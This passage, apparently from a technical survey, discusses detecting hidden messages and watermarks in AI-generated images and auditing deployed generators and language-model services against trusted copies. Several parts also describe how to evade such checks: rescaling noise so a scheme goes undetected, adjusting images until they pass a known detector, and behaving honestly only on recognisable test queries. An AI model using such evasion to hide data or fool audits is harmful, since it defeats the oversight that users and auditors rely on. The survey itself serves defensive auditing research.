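In a second test, Zhu and colleagues replaced half of the clean generated images with photographs. Three of the four image networks now classified 70–74% of the images correctly for the four schemes that no detector had detected before. Their accuracy rose because they had learned to recognise generated images, not because the messages were easier to detect.

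Half the test images are stego images, a quarter are clean generated images and a quarter are photographs. A detector that labels every generated image "stego" and every photograph "clean" is right 75% of the time without using any evidence of hidden messages. It would also flag every innocent user of the generator. A useful test has to compare stego images with clean images from the same generator.

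### Stego images that look too normal

Hu and colleagues designed mas-GRDH, one of the four schemes that Zhu and colleagues couldn't detect. But *Targeted Pooled Latent-Space Steganalysis Applied to Generative Steganography, with a Fix* shows that mas-GRDH changes the noise distribution. The scheme writes 16,384 message bits as +1 or −1 and mixes them using a secret rotation. A rotation doesn't change the length of a list of numbers (the square root of the sum of their squares), so the length is always √16,384, or 128. The length of ordinary noise also averages 128, but with a variance of about 0.5.

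Making the image and then recovering the noise blurs this difference. In an experiment with 20,000 clean and 20,000 stego images from Stable Diffusion 1.5, the recovered lengths averaged 122.5 in both groups, with a variance of 5.50 for clean images and 4.91 for stego images. A test designed for this scheme had an average error of 48.4% on single images, close to the result of Zhu and colleagues. On batches of 100 images, the error fell to 34.0%, or to 30.0% when the generator used 50 steps instead of 20.

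An ordinary one-class detector would do worse than guessing here. If it flagged the 1% of clean images with the most unusual lengths, it would flag only about 0.6% of stego images, because their lengths lie closer to the average. An investigator who didn't know the scheme would have to test whether the lengths in a large batch vary too much or too little. If the lengths are Gaussian and the false-alarm rate is 1%, this test would need about 1,150 images, all carrying messages, to detect the scheme half the time.

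The sender can remove the flaw by drawing the length at random from the distribution it normally has and rescaling the noise to match. The error then returned to nearly 50%, even for batches, and the receiver still decoded about 97.5% of the bits. Zhu and colleagues argue that adjusting a given encoder to make messages easier to read also makes them easier to detect. This case shows that a better encoder can improve security without reducing accuracy.

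### Finding watermarks without the key

An invisible watermark is also a hidden message, although its purpose is usually to identify the image's owner or origin. Normally only software made for a particular watermark can find it. In *AWPD*, Ao, Du and colleagues (2026) tried to detect whether an image carries any watermark. They assembled about 94,000 watermarked and 96,000 clean images, including photographs, digital art and AI-generated pictures. The nine watermarking methods ranged from overwriting last bits to SynthID, Stable Signature and Tree-Ring, which mark AI-generated images.

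To simulate encountering an unknown watermark, Ao and colleagues held out each of nine watermarking methods in turn. They trained a network on clean images and images with the other eight watermarks, then tested it on the ninth. They report that their network detected unseen watermarks better than existing networks did. Because it is a two-class detector, it can succeed only where a new watermark resembles those in its training data. They expect such a resemblance because most invisible watermarks change an image's finest details.

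That reasoning is weaker for watermarks in the starting noise, which shape the whole picture. Neither the image networks nor the noise features of Zhu and colleagues could detect one such watermark, Gaussian Shading, in single images, even after training on examples of it. For watermarks based on pseudorandom codes, the proofs described earlier rule out any efficient detector without the key, if their assumptions hold.

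Watermarks built into a generator also make it hard to collect clean images. If a company watermarks every image its generator produces, a detector may learn to recognise the generator instead of the watermark. Ao and colleagues took their clean images from matching sources, which guards against this only if the generator can also produce images without the watermark.

### Detectors trained only on real photographs

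One-class training is already used for a related problem, telling AI-generated images from photographs. In that case, P0 is the distribution of real photographs, and H1 covers any generated image. A perfect detector of this kind would flag a generator's clean and stego images alike. This task is in one respect easier than detecting hidden messages, because the whole image comes from a different process, whereas adding a message to a finished image changes only some of its values, each by one.

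*Fully AI-Generated Image Detection* (2025), a survey, describes several ways to learn from photographs alone. One uses a network trained on real photographs to restore detail to shrunken images. It usually restores photographs more faithfully than generated images, so a poor restoration suggests that the image was generated. Another method, RIGID, adds slight noise to an image and measures how much a large vision network's description of it changes. The description tends to change less for photographs.

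*RealStats* (2026) combines several such measurements, using only their distributions among real images. It also shows a problem with relying on any one of them. The curvature of a learned density around an image, for example, is lower for images from the generator SDXL than for photographs, but higher for images from StyleGAN2. A detector that flags only low values would miss StyleGAN2's images, much as one that flags unusual lengths misses the scheme by Hu and colleagues.

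Other detectors need no training on labelled images. *Manifold Induced Biases for Zero-shot and Few-shot Detection of Generated Images* (Brokman, Giloni and Hofman, 2025) uses an existing diffusion model to measure how typical an image is of generated content, and reports better results than earlier methods across 20 generators. *Efficient Zero-Shot AI-Generated Image Detection* (Sonoda and Srinivasan, 2026) slightly alters an image's frequencies and measures a vision network's response. Its AUC on one difficult collection was nearly 10% higher than the best earlier method's.

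These successes suggest that a detector can recognise images from an unfamiliar generator without having seen examples of its output, at least when the measurements suit the task. But some of the detectors may have benefited from generated images more than their descriptions imply. According to the 2025 survey, many of them use large vision networks that may have been trained on such images, since the companies that build these networks don't necessarily exclude them.

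## Comparing a deployed generator with a trusted copy

An investigator who checks an AI image service may be able to get a trusted copy of its generator, such as the published weights of an open model or a version that an auditor saved before the service opened. A one-class detector fitted to the copy's images could then test whether the deployed generator's images still look the same. The procedure would be:

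1. Run the trusted copy on prompts like those that users send, with the same image size, number of steps and other settings as the service.
2. Resize and compress its images in the same way as the service.
3. Fit the detector to most of these images.
4. Score the rest, and use their scores to set a threshold or calculate conformal p-values.
5. Score the deployed generator's images.

A service could make its images carry hidden data in several ways:

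- **Altering finished images.** The service generates a picture normally and then changes some pixels or JPEG coefficients, as a sender would with a photograph.
- **Biasing the sampling.** The service picks the starting noise, or picks one of several finished candidates, so that its choice encodes the data.
- **Changing the weights.** The service retrains part of the model, such as the decoder, so that every output carries a mark.

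The comparison can only reveal changes made since the copy was taken, so it cannot detect a signal already present in the copy. If the developer trained a mark into the weights before the investigator obtained them, both generators produce it and H0 is true, even though every image carries hidden data.

How much an investigator can detect also depends on what they know about each image. They may have only the image, the image and its prompt, or both of these and the random seed, which is the number from which the generator computes its starting noise. Most experiments that compare a deployed model with a trusted copy use language models and test whether the provider has secretly switched to a cheaper model. Few test for hidden messages.

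### Images alone

Yao and Juarez (2026), in *FARE*, ran the experiment closest to this proposal. They wanted to know whether an image service still uses the generator that an auditor certified. For each certified generator, they trained a detector on 100,000 of its images, set the threshold with another 10,000 and tested on 10,000 more. They did not train on photographs or images from other generators.

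The detector cuts an image into squares 32 pixels wide. Its first layer predicts each pixel from its neighbours and keeps the residual, and the later layers turn the residuals into a score for each square. The image's score is the average score of its ten highest-scoring squares.

To stop the network from accepting everything, Yao and Juarez also trained it to reject altered versions of the same squares. They made some by blurring, compressing or cropping the clean images, or by adding noise to them. For the others, they searched for small changes that the current network was most likely to accept, which moves its decision boundary closer to the clean data.

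Swaps between versions of Stable Diffusion were among the hardest to detect. The table gives the share that the detector caught at three false-alarm rates, for single images and for averages over several images.

| Images averaged | 1% false alarms | 0.5% false alarms | 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.6% | 85.5% | 62.4% |
| 5 | 99.5% | 99.1% | 98.3% |
| 10 | 99.7% | 99.4% | 98.8% |

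The hardest model switch to detect was from version 1.4 to 1.5, which the detector caught in 85.9% of single images at a 1% false alarm rate. It also caught many changes within one model. For Stable Diffusion 2.1, it flagged 86.4% of images after the weights were reduced to 6 bits each, and 98.3% at 4 bits. It flagged 80.9% after the number of generation steps was cut from 20 to 10.

These results depend heavily on the altered squares. Without them, the detector caught 1.6% of swaps between Stable Diffusion versions, hardly more than the false-alarm rate. Four standard one-class methods caught 1–3%. So a detector can recognise deviations it was not trained on, but in this case its designers had to guess which kinds of small change matter.

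Yao and Juarez didn't test hidden messages, but the size of the changes used in training gives a hint of what their detector might catch. Each altered square has 3,072 colour values. If these run from 0 to 1, the changes found by search are as large overall as changing 58 to 84 of the values by one grey level. Such a detector might therefore react to a message that changes 2–3% of the values. But the training changes can be fractions of a grey level spread over the whole square, while J-UNIWARD changes values by whole grey levels, mostly where the image is noisy. Only a test could show how much of the detector's sensitivity carries over to such messages.

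In *Finding needles in a haystack*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024) searched unlabelled image collections for invisible watermarks, using a collection of clean images as a reference and without knowing the watermarking method. The AUC was above 0.9 in most collections with one kind of watermark and above 0.7 in harder collections with several. These figures are encouraging, but they don't show how the method performs at very low false-alarm rates.

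### Images with their prompts

An investigator who knows the prompts can give the trusted copy the same ones. Suppose an image's subject accounts for 80% of the variance in its score, and the investigator compares each deployed image with the average of ten images the trusted copy makes from the same prompt. The variance of the difference is then 0.2 + 0.2/10 = 0.22 of the original variance, so the test needs only 22% as many deployed images to detect the same shift. A change in what users ask for also no longer matters, because the reference images change with it.

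Judging single images this way is slow. A p-value of 1 in 10,000 for one image would require 9,999 fresh images from its prompt. Yao and Juarez measured 1.3 seconds per image for Stable Diffusion 2.1 on a current graphics processor, so generating them would take 3.6 hours. Most tests instead draw a few reference images for each of many prompts and pool the results.

In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) developed such a test for text. They sampled answers to the same prompts from a reference model and a service, and measured the maximum mean discrepancy between the two sets. Their kernel counts the positions where two answers have the same token (a word or part of a word).

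In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of ten answers per prompt, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% at a false-alarm rate of 5%. The changes included lower number precision and a watermark that biases the model's choice of words. The watermark result shows that a comparison with a reference can expose biased sampling without the key. However, that watermark isn't designed to be undetectable, and the proofs described earlier still hold for schemes that are.

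Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. The researchers accepted either 32-bit or 16-bit weights as legitimate and flagged a service only if its answers differed from both, as 11 services' answers did. One flagged service's answers were about as far from the reference Llama model's as GPT-3.5 Turbo's were, but the test couldn't show what the company had changed.

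A provider might also cheat only some of the time. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) considers providers who recognise test queries, or who randomly mix answers from the advertised model and a substitute. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) also studies random mixing, and gives more weight than earlier work to harmless differences between honest providers. Companies that serve the same language model use different randomness settings, repetition penalties and hidden instructions, often without documenting them. An honest service's outputs may therefore follow any of many distributions, and H0 has to cover them all.

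Their score for an answer is

z = (surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation

The surprise is −log of the answer's probability under the advertised model. This is the quantity that the typicality test examines, but here only unusually high values count as suspicious. The test has three steps:

1. Find the temperature, a setting that controls how random the text is, at which the scores of the whole batch average about zero.
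2. Count the answers that still score above 3.
3. Flag the service if the count exceeds the threshold for the most variable of 16 to 19 legitimate configurations.

With 200 requests, the test flagged each of the 26 honest services with ordinary settings in at most 6.9% of simulated checks. When a substitute model wrote 10% of the answers, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Mei and colleagues also calibrated two earlier tests, including an adapted version of Gao and colleagues' test, to the same range of legitimate configurations. Neither detected 10% substitution at all in the main comparison on short answers.

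An honest service can easily fail the test. When Mei and colleagues left repetition penalties out of the legitimate configurations, one version of the test flagged the model developer's own service in 26.9% of checks. Including the penalties reduced this to 3.5%.

The first step would cause trouble for an investigator looking for hidden data, because it removes any batch-wide shift that resembles a change in temperature. A substitute model produces a few very strange answers, which survive this correction, but a message spread thinly over every output might not.

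For images, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *PromptLA*, tested whether someone had modified a text-to-image model. They generated batches of images from one prompt and described each batch with Inception-v3, a network trained to recognise objects. For each prompt they calculated

β = D(P‖Q) / D(P‖P′) − 1

P and P′ are two batches of images from the original model, Q is a batch from the suspect model, and D is relative entropy. If the two original batches differ by 2.0 and the suspect batch differs from the original by 2.6, β is (2.6 − 2.0)/2.0 = 0.3. Dividing by D(P‖P′) corrects for prompts whose images vary widely even when the model is unmodified. The method tries many prompts and reports a modification if β exceeds a threshold for any of them.

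Over 13 modifications of four models, the average AUC was about 0.97. But the method also wrongly flagged an untouched Stable Diffusion 1.5 as modified in two or five of 20 checks (10% or 25%), depending on the method's settings. These checks used about 1,400 to 1,650 images each on average.

Cropping and JPEG compression at quality 85 barely reduced the AUC. Zhang and colleagues count this as a strength, since a service may process its images for innocent reasons. But it is a weakness for detecting hidden messages, because features that change little under compression will probably also barely respond to changes of one grey level. Yao and Juarez instead trained their detector to reject compressed images, which makes it more promising for hidden messages but also more likely to flag an ordinary change of file settings.

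Special prompts can reduce the work needed for a check. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verify Claimed Text-to-Image Models via Boundary-Aware Prompt Optimization*, looked for prompts that leave a model undecided between two subjects. When they gradually blended a prompt for a corgi with one for a bagel, Stable Diffusion 2.1 switched subjects when the bagel's share was between 35% and 65%, and Stable Diffusion XL between 45% and 70%. A prompt in the advertised model's undecided range should give mixed results on that model and consistent ones on others. They checked this with ten images per prompt. This method would miss a message added to finished images, because the subjects would stay the same.

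### Images with their prompts and seeds

The prompt, the seed and the settings determine a generator's output almost completely. An investigator who has all three can run the trusted copy with them and compare its image directly with the deployed generator's. The remaining variation comes mainly from rounding. Computers round after each operation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order depends on the processor, the software and how busy the server is.

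Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, developed this kind of check for text. A language model gives every possible next token a score, adds random noise to each score and picks the highest total. With the seed, the investigator can reproduce the noise. Suppose the trusted copy gives these values:

| Token | Model's score | Noise from the seed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.0 | 0.3 | 5.3 |
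| B | 4.8 | 0.6 | 5.4 |
| C | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |

The copy picks B. If the service returned A, the difference is 0.1, which rounding could explain. If it returned C, the difference is 4.2, which rounding almost certainly couldn't. The investigator averages these differences over many tokens and compares the result with averages from honest runs on several kinds of hardware.

In Karvonen and colleagues' tests on three language models, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. Within 300 tokens, their method distinguished 4-bit weights from the original 16-bit ones with an AUC above 0.999, measured over false-alarm rates up to 1%. Subtler changes took a few thousand tokens to detect. They note that RUT, a test that compares each answer with about 100 reference answers, couldn't reliably detect 8-bit weights, whereas their method could within a few thousand tokens.

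Differences between honest systems caused problems here too. For the largest model, the test could detect a small change in temperature when the investigator and the service used the same type of processor, but not when they used different types, because honest runs then varied too much. Another software package differed from the reference about as much as one of the deliberate faults did. Karvonen and colleagues left that package out of the main results and concluded that users have to decide which differences to accept.

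Fixing the seed also limits what a service can hide. A scheme that encodes data in the starting noise may be undetectable from the images alone, but if the seed determines the noise, changing the noise produces a picture that doesn't match the trusted copy's. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) applies this idea to text and measures how much apparent randomness remains after the seed is fixed. The seeds must come from the user, the investigator or a public source of random numbers. If the service chose them, it could encode data in its choices, and every recomputed image would still match.

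Karvonen and colleagues also tried comparing compressed records of the model's internal calculations, and needed only two tokens to detect 4-bit weights. This approach doesn't require a shared seed, but it would be a poor choice for detecting biased sampling, because a service could choose any text, run the correct model on it and report an accurate record.

There is less evidence about recomputing images. *Secure Multiparty Generative AI* (2024) reports an experiment in which separate servers ran the same image generator with the same inputs, then compared short codes designed to stay the same when an image changes slightly. The codes matched for 97.3% of images and, in a similar experiment, for 98.9% of texts. At a million images a day, a 2.7% mismatch rate would cause about 27,000 false alarms a day.

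The same source calculates that a majority vote would be right 99.79% of the time with three servers and 99.998% with seven, which would cut the false alarms to about 2,100 and 20. This assumes that mismatches are independent, so voting will help less if certain pictures are sensitive to rounding on every server. A code that tolerates slight changes may also tolerate a hidden message.

Comparing the pixels themselves could be much more sensitive. Suppose that rounding changes 0.1% of the 786,432 colour values in a 512 by 512 image, each by one and independently. Clean images would then differ from the recomputed version in 786 values on average, with a standard deviation of 28, and a threshold of 890 would give a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000. Hiding 50 characters by overwriting last bits changes about 200 values, which would put nearly every image with such a message over the threshold.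 Real rounding errors pass through many generation steps and probably vary widely between images, so an investigator would have to measure them before relying on such figures.

If the service and the investigator could make the calculation exactly repeatable, even one changed value would be evidence. *EigenAI* (2026) is a company's description of its own language-model system, which is designed to produce outputs that match bit for bit, so that an equality check can settle a dispute. Exact repeatability requires controlling the hardware, the software and the order of operations, and a service that uses several types of processor may not want to accept those restrictions.

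Recomputing an image takes as much computation as generating it. At 1.3 seconds per image, recomputing a million images a day would keep about 15 processors busy around the clock. Checking a random sample is enough to find a deviation that affects many images, but not a rare one. If the service hides data in one image in 10,000, a random sample of 1,000 has a less than 10% chance of including such an image.

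### How drift multiplies false alarms

Investigators without the seeds have to rely on the distribution of scores. If the scores of clean images follow a normal distribution, a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 puts the threshold 3.72 standard deviations above the mean. If the service produces a million clean images a day, about 100 of them will trigger an alarm.

Now suppose that a software update raises every score by one standard deviation. An image needs to be only 2.72 standard deviations above the new mean to cross the threshold, and about 3,300 images a day will do so. None of them contains a message. Smaller shifts have little effect on single images:

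| Harmless rise in the mean score | False alarms per day from single images | Groups of 2,500 images flagged per day, out of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0.04 |
| 0.05 | 122 | 45 |
| 0.1 | 148 | 360 |
| 1 | 3,300 | 400 |

The last column tests the average score of 2,500 images instead. The number of images needed to detect a shift of δ standard deviations is

n = ((3.72 + 1.28) / δ)²

The 3.72 keeps the false-alarm rate at 1 in 10,000 and the 1.28 gives a detection rate of 90%. For a shift of 0.1, n is 2,500. The test would quickly catch a service that hides data in every image and raises the scores by that much, even though each image looks almost normal on its own.

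With no drift, pooling reduces false alarms from 100 a day to one every 25 days. But the formula applies to any shift in the scores, whatever its cause. A harmless update that raises the scores by 0.1 triggers an alarm in 90% of groups, as does a hidden message that raises them by the same amount. Collecting more images makes an alarm more likely in both cases.

Pooling is also less sensitive when few images carry hidden messages. If a message raises an image's score by one standard deviation, but only 1% of images contain a message, the mean rises by 0.01 standard deviations and the test needs 250,000 images. A harmless drift too small to notice in other ways could raise the mean by the same amount.

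As with pooled p-values, the reference set has to grow with the number of deployed images tested, because the investigator has to estimate the clean mean from the copy's images. With 100,000 reference images, the error in this estimate raises the number of deployed images needed to detect a shift of 0.1 only from 2,500 to 2,565. But if the investigator uses the same reference set to test the average of a million deployed images and ignores this error, the false-alarm rate rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 13%.

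One remedy is to decide in advance how much drift to accept. If the investigator treats any shift up to 0.1 as harmless and raises the threshold by that amount, the false-alarm rate stays at 1 in 10,000 even when the drift reaches 0.1. Detecting a shift of 0.2 then takes 2,500 images instead of 625, and hidden data that shift the scores by less than 0.1 would go undetected at any sample size. Mei and colleagues made the same trade-off when they set their threshold for the most variable honest configuration.

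### Harmless reasons for a difference

*Auditing a Moving Target* (2026), which concerns language models, distinguishes two ways a provider can change a service while keeping its name. In version drift, the model stays the same but the provider changes the infrastructure, safety filters or default settings. In product drift, the provider replaces or removes the model. Either can make an earlier audit out of date without any sign of this in the audit's results. An image service can change in the same ways, and the trusted copy would not include these changes unless the provider disclosed them.

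**Software and number precision.** A new processor or software library changes the rounding. This may be too slight to affect a test on single images, but the pooled test can detect very small shifts. Storing the weights with fewer bits has a larger effect, as Yao and Juarez found with 6-bit and 4-bit weights. They left out 8-bit weights because these are a common default and usually preserve quality, so we can't tell from their study how often switching to 8-bit weights would cause an alarm.

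**Faster generation.** Providers can save money by using versions of a generator that need fewer steps. *DefaultShift* (2026) compared 14 pairs of image generators, each with a reference model and a faster replacement, and found that the replacements changed details that the prompt leaves open, mainly colours. Users might not mind a colour shift, but it would change the images' statistics. When Yao and Juarez cut a generator from 20 steps to 10, it produced images in about half the time, and the detector flagged four in five of them.

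**Changing prompts.** Suppose logos score half a standard deviation higher than other images, and their share of requests rises by 20 percentage points during an election campaign. The mean score then rises by 0.1 standard deviations, enough to trigger the pooled test. Investigators can avoid this if they know the prompts. Otherwise, they have to hope that the features don't depend on an image's subject, as the fine statistics in Mallet and colleagues' tests largely didn't.

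Yao and Juarez checked this by training on one category of prompt, such as animals, and testing on the others. Their detector caught 97.7–99.3% of swaps between Stable Diffusion versions. They don't report a separate false-alarm rate for the unfamiliar prompts, the figure that matters most for drift. The detection rates were higher than the 92.6% in the main test. This may be because the prompts came from a different collection, or because unfamiliar subjects raised all the scores, including those of clean images.

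**Safety filters.** A filter that blocks some finished images changes the average score of those that remain. If it removes 5% of images, and these score one standard deviation above average, the mean of the rest falls by about 0.05 standard deviations. A filter that rewrites prompts can have a larger effect. In the text experiments of Mei and colleagues, a service that added its own instructions to every request failed 79% of checks on short answers and 99% on long ones, although its documentation disclosed the practice. If an investigator recomputes images, a rewritten prompt would produce a visibly different picture, so the investigator would need the rewritten prompt to make the comparison.

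**Compression and resizing** probably disrupt a detector of hidden messages the most, as the earlier compression tests suggest. A new JPEG setting is also one of the easier causes to remove, since the file records its compression table and the investigator can compress the copy's images the same way.

### Refitting after an update

After a legitimate update, the old detector compares the service with a generator that the service no longer uses, so the investigator needs a new trusted copy, new reference images and a new threshold. For Stable Diffusion 2.1, generating the 110,000 images that Yao and Juarez used for training and calibration would take one processor about 40 hours. Yao and Juarez found that 10,000 training images worked almost as well for detecting swaps between Stable Diffusion versions, which would cut the time to about seven hours, plus the time to train the detector.

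Finding a new copy to trust is harder. If the provider supplies it, the provider could have put the hidden signal into that copy too. Fitting the detector to recent images from the deployed service is more convenient, but any message already in those images becomes part of the detector's baseline for clean images.

Regular refitting to deployed images could let a signal grow unnoticed. Suppose a service raises the scores by 0.02 standard deviations each week, and the investigator refits every week. A pooled test on 2,500 images detects a step of that size only 0.3% of the time. After a year the total shift is more than one standard deviation, but no weekly comparison measures it. Continuing to test against the original copy would reveal the accumulated change, though the investigator would then have to work out how much of it came from legitimate updates.

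A provider can help by announcing updates in advance and giving the auditor the old and new versions together. The auditor can run both on the same prompts and seeds, add one change at a time, and see which change moves the scores. Any shift that remains after accounting for the announced changes deserves a closer look. This approach needs the provider's cooperation, as does the method of Yao and Juarez, which assumes that the provider was honest during certification.

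### What an alarm would prove

An alarm on one image shows only that the image is unusual for the trusted copy. An alarm from a large pooled test is much stronger evidence that the service's images, as a group, differ from the reference images. It doesn't identify which images are responsible, and it can't show whether the cause is a hidden message, a new software library or a poorly matched set of prompts. Yao and Juarez make the same point about their detector. If an innocent process and a malicious one change the images the same way, no test on the images can tell the two processes apart.

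A mismatch after recomputation is more informative, because the investigator can see where the two images differ. If the subject or layout is different, the service probably used another prompt, seed or model. If a filter or a different resizing method caused the mismatch, the differences should follow edges or cover the whole image evenly. Scattered changes of one grey level that are concentrated in noisy areas and too numerous to come from rounding would suggest a hidden message much more strongly. The investigator would still want to extract a readable message, or find the program that embedded it, before accusing anyone.

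The absence of an alarm is also hard to interpret. The features may not respond to the hiding method, the signal may have been in the trusted copy from the start, or the service may use a scheme that nobody can detect in the images without the key. A provider who knows the detector could also adjust images until they pass. Yao and Juarez simulated such a provider with full knowledge of their detector. It could make fewer than 1% of the flagged images pass without visible changes, but 78% in one of the tests when visible changes were allowed.

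A provider could also behave honestly only when it recognises a test. Karvonen and colleagues warn that if text checks use a special setting with no randomness, a provider could run the correct model only for those requests. Strange prompts like the half-corgi, half-bagel ones would be just as easy to spot. Investigators can reduce this risk by checking images that ordinary users requested, if those users agree to share their prompts and, for recomputation, their seeds.
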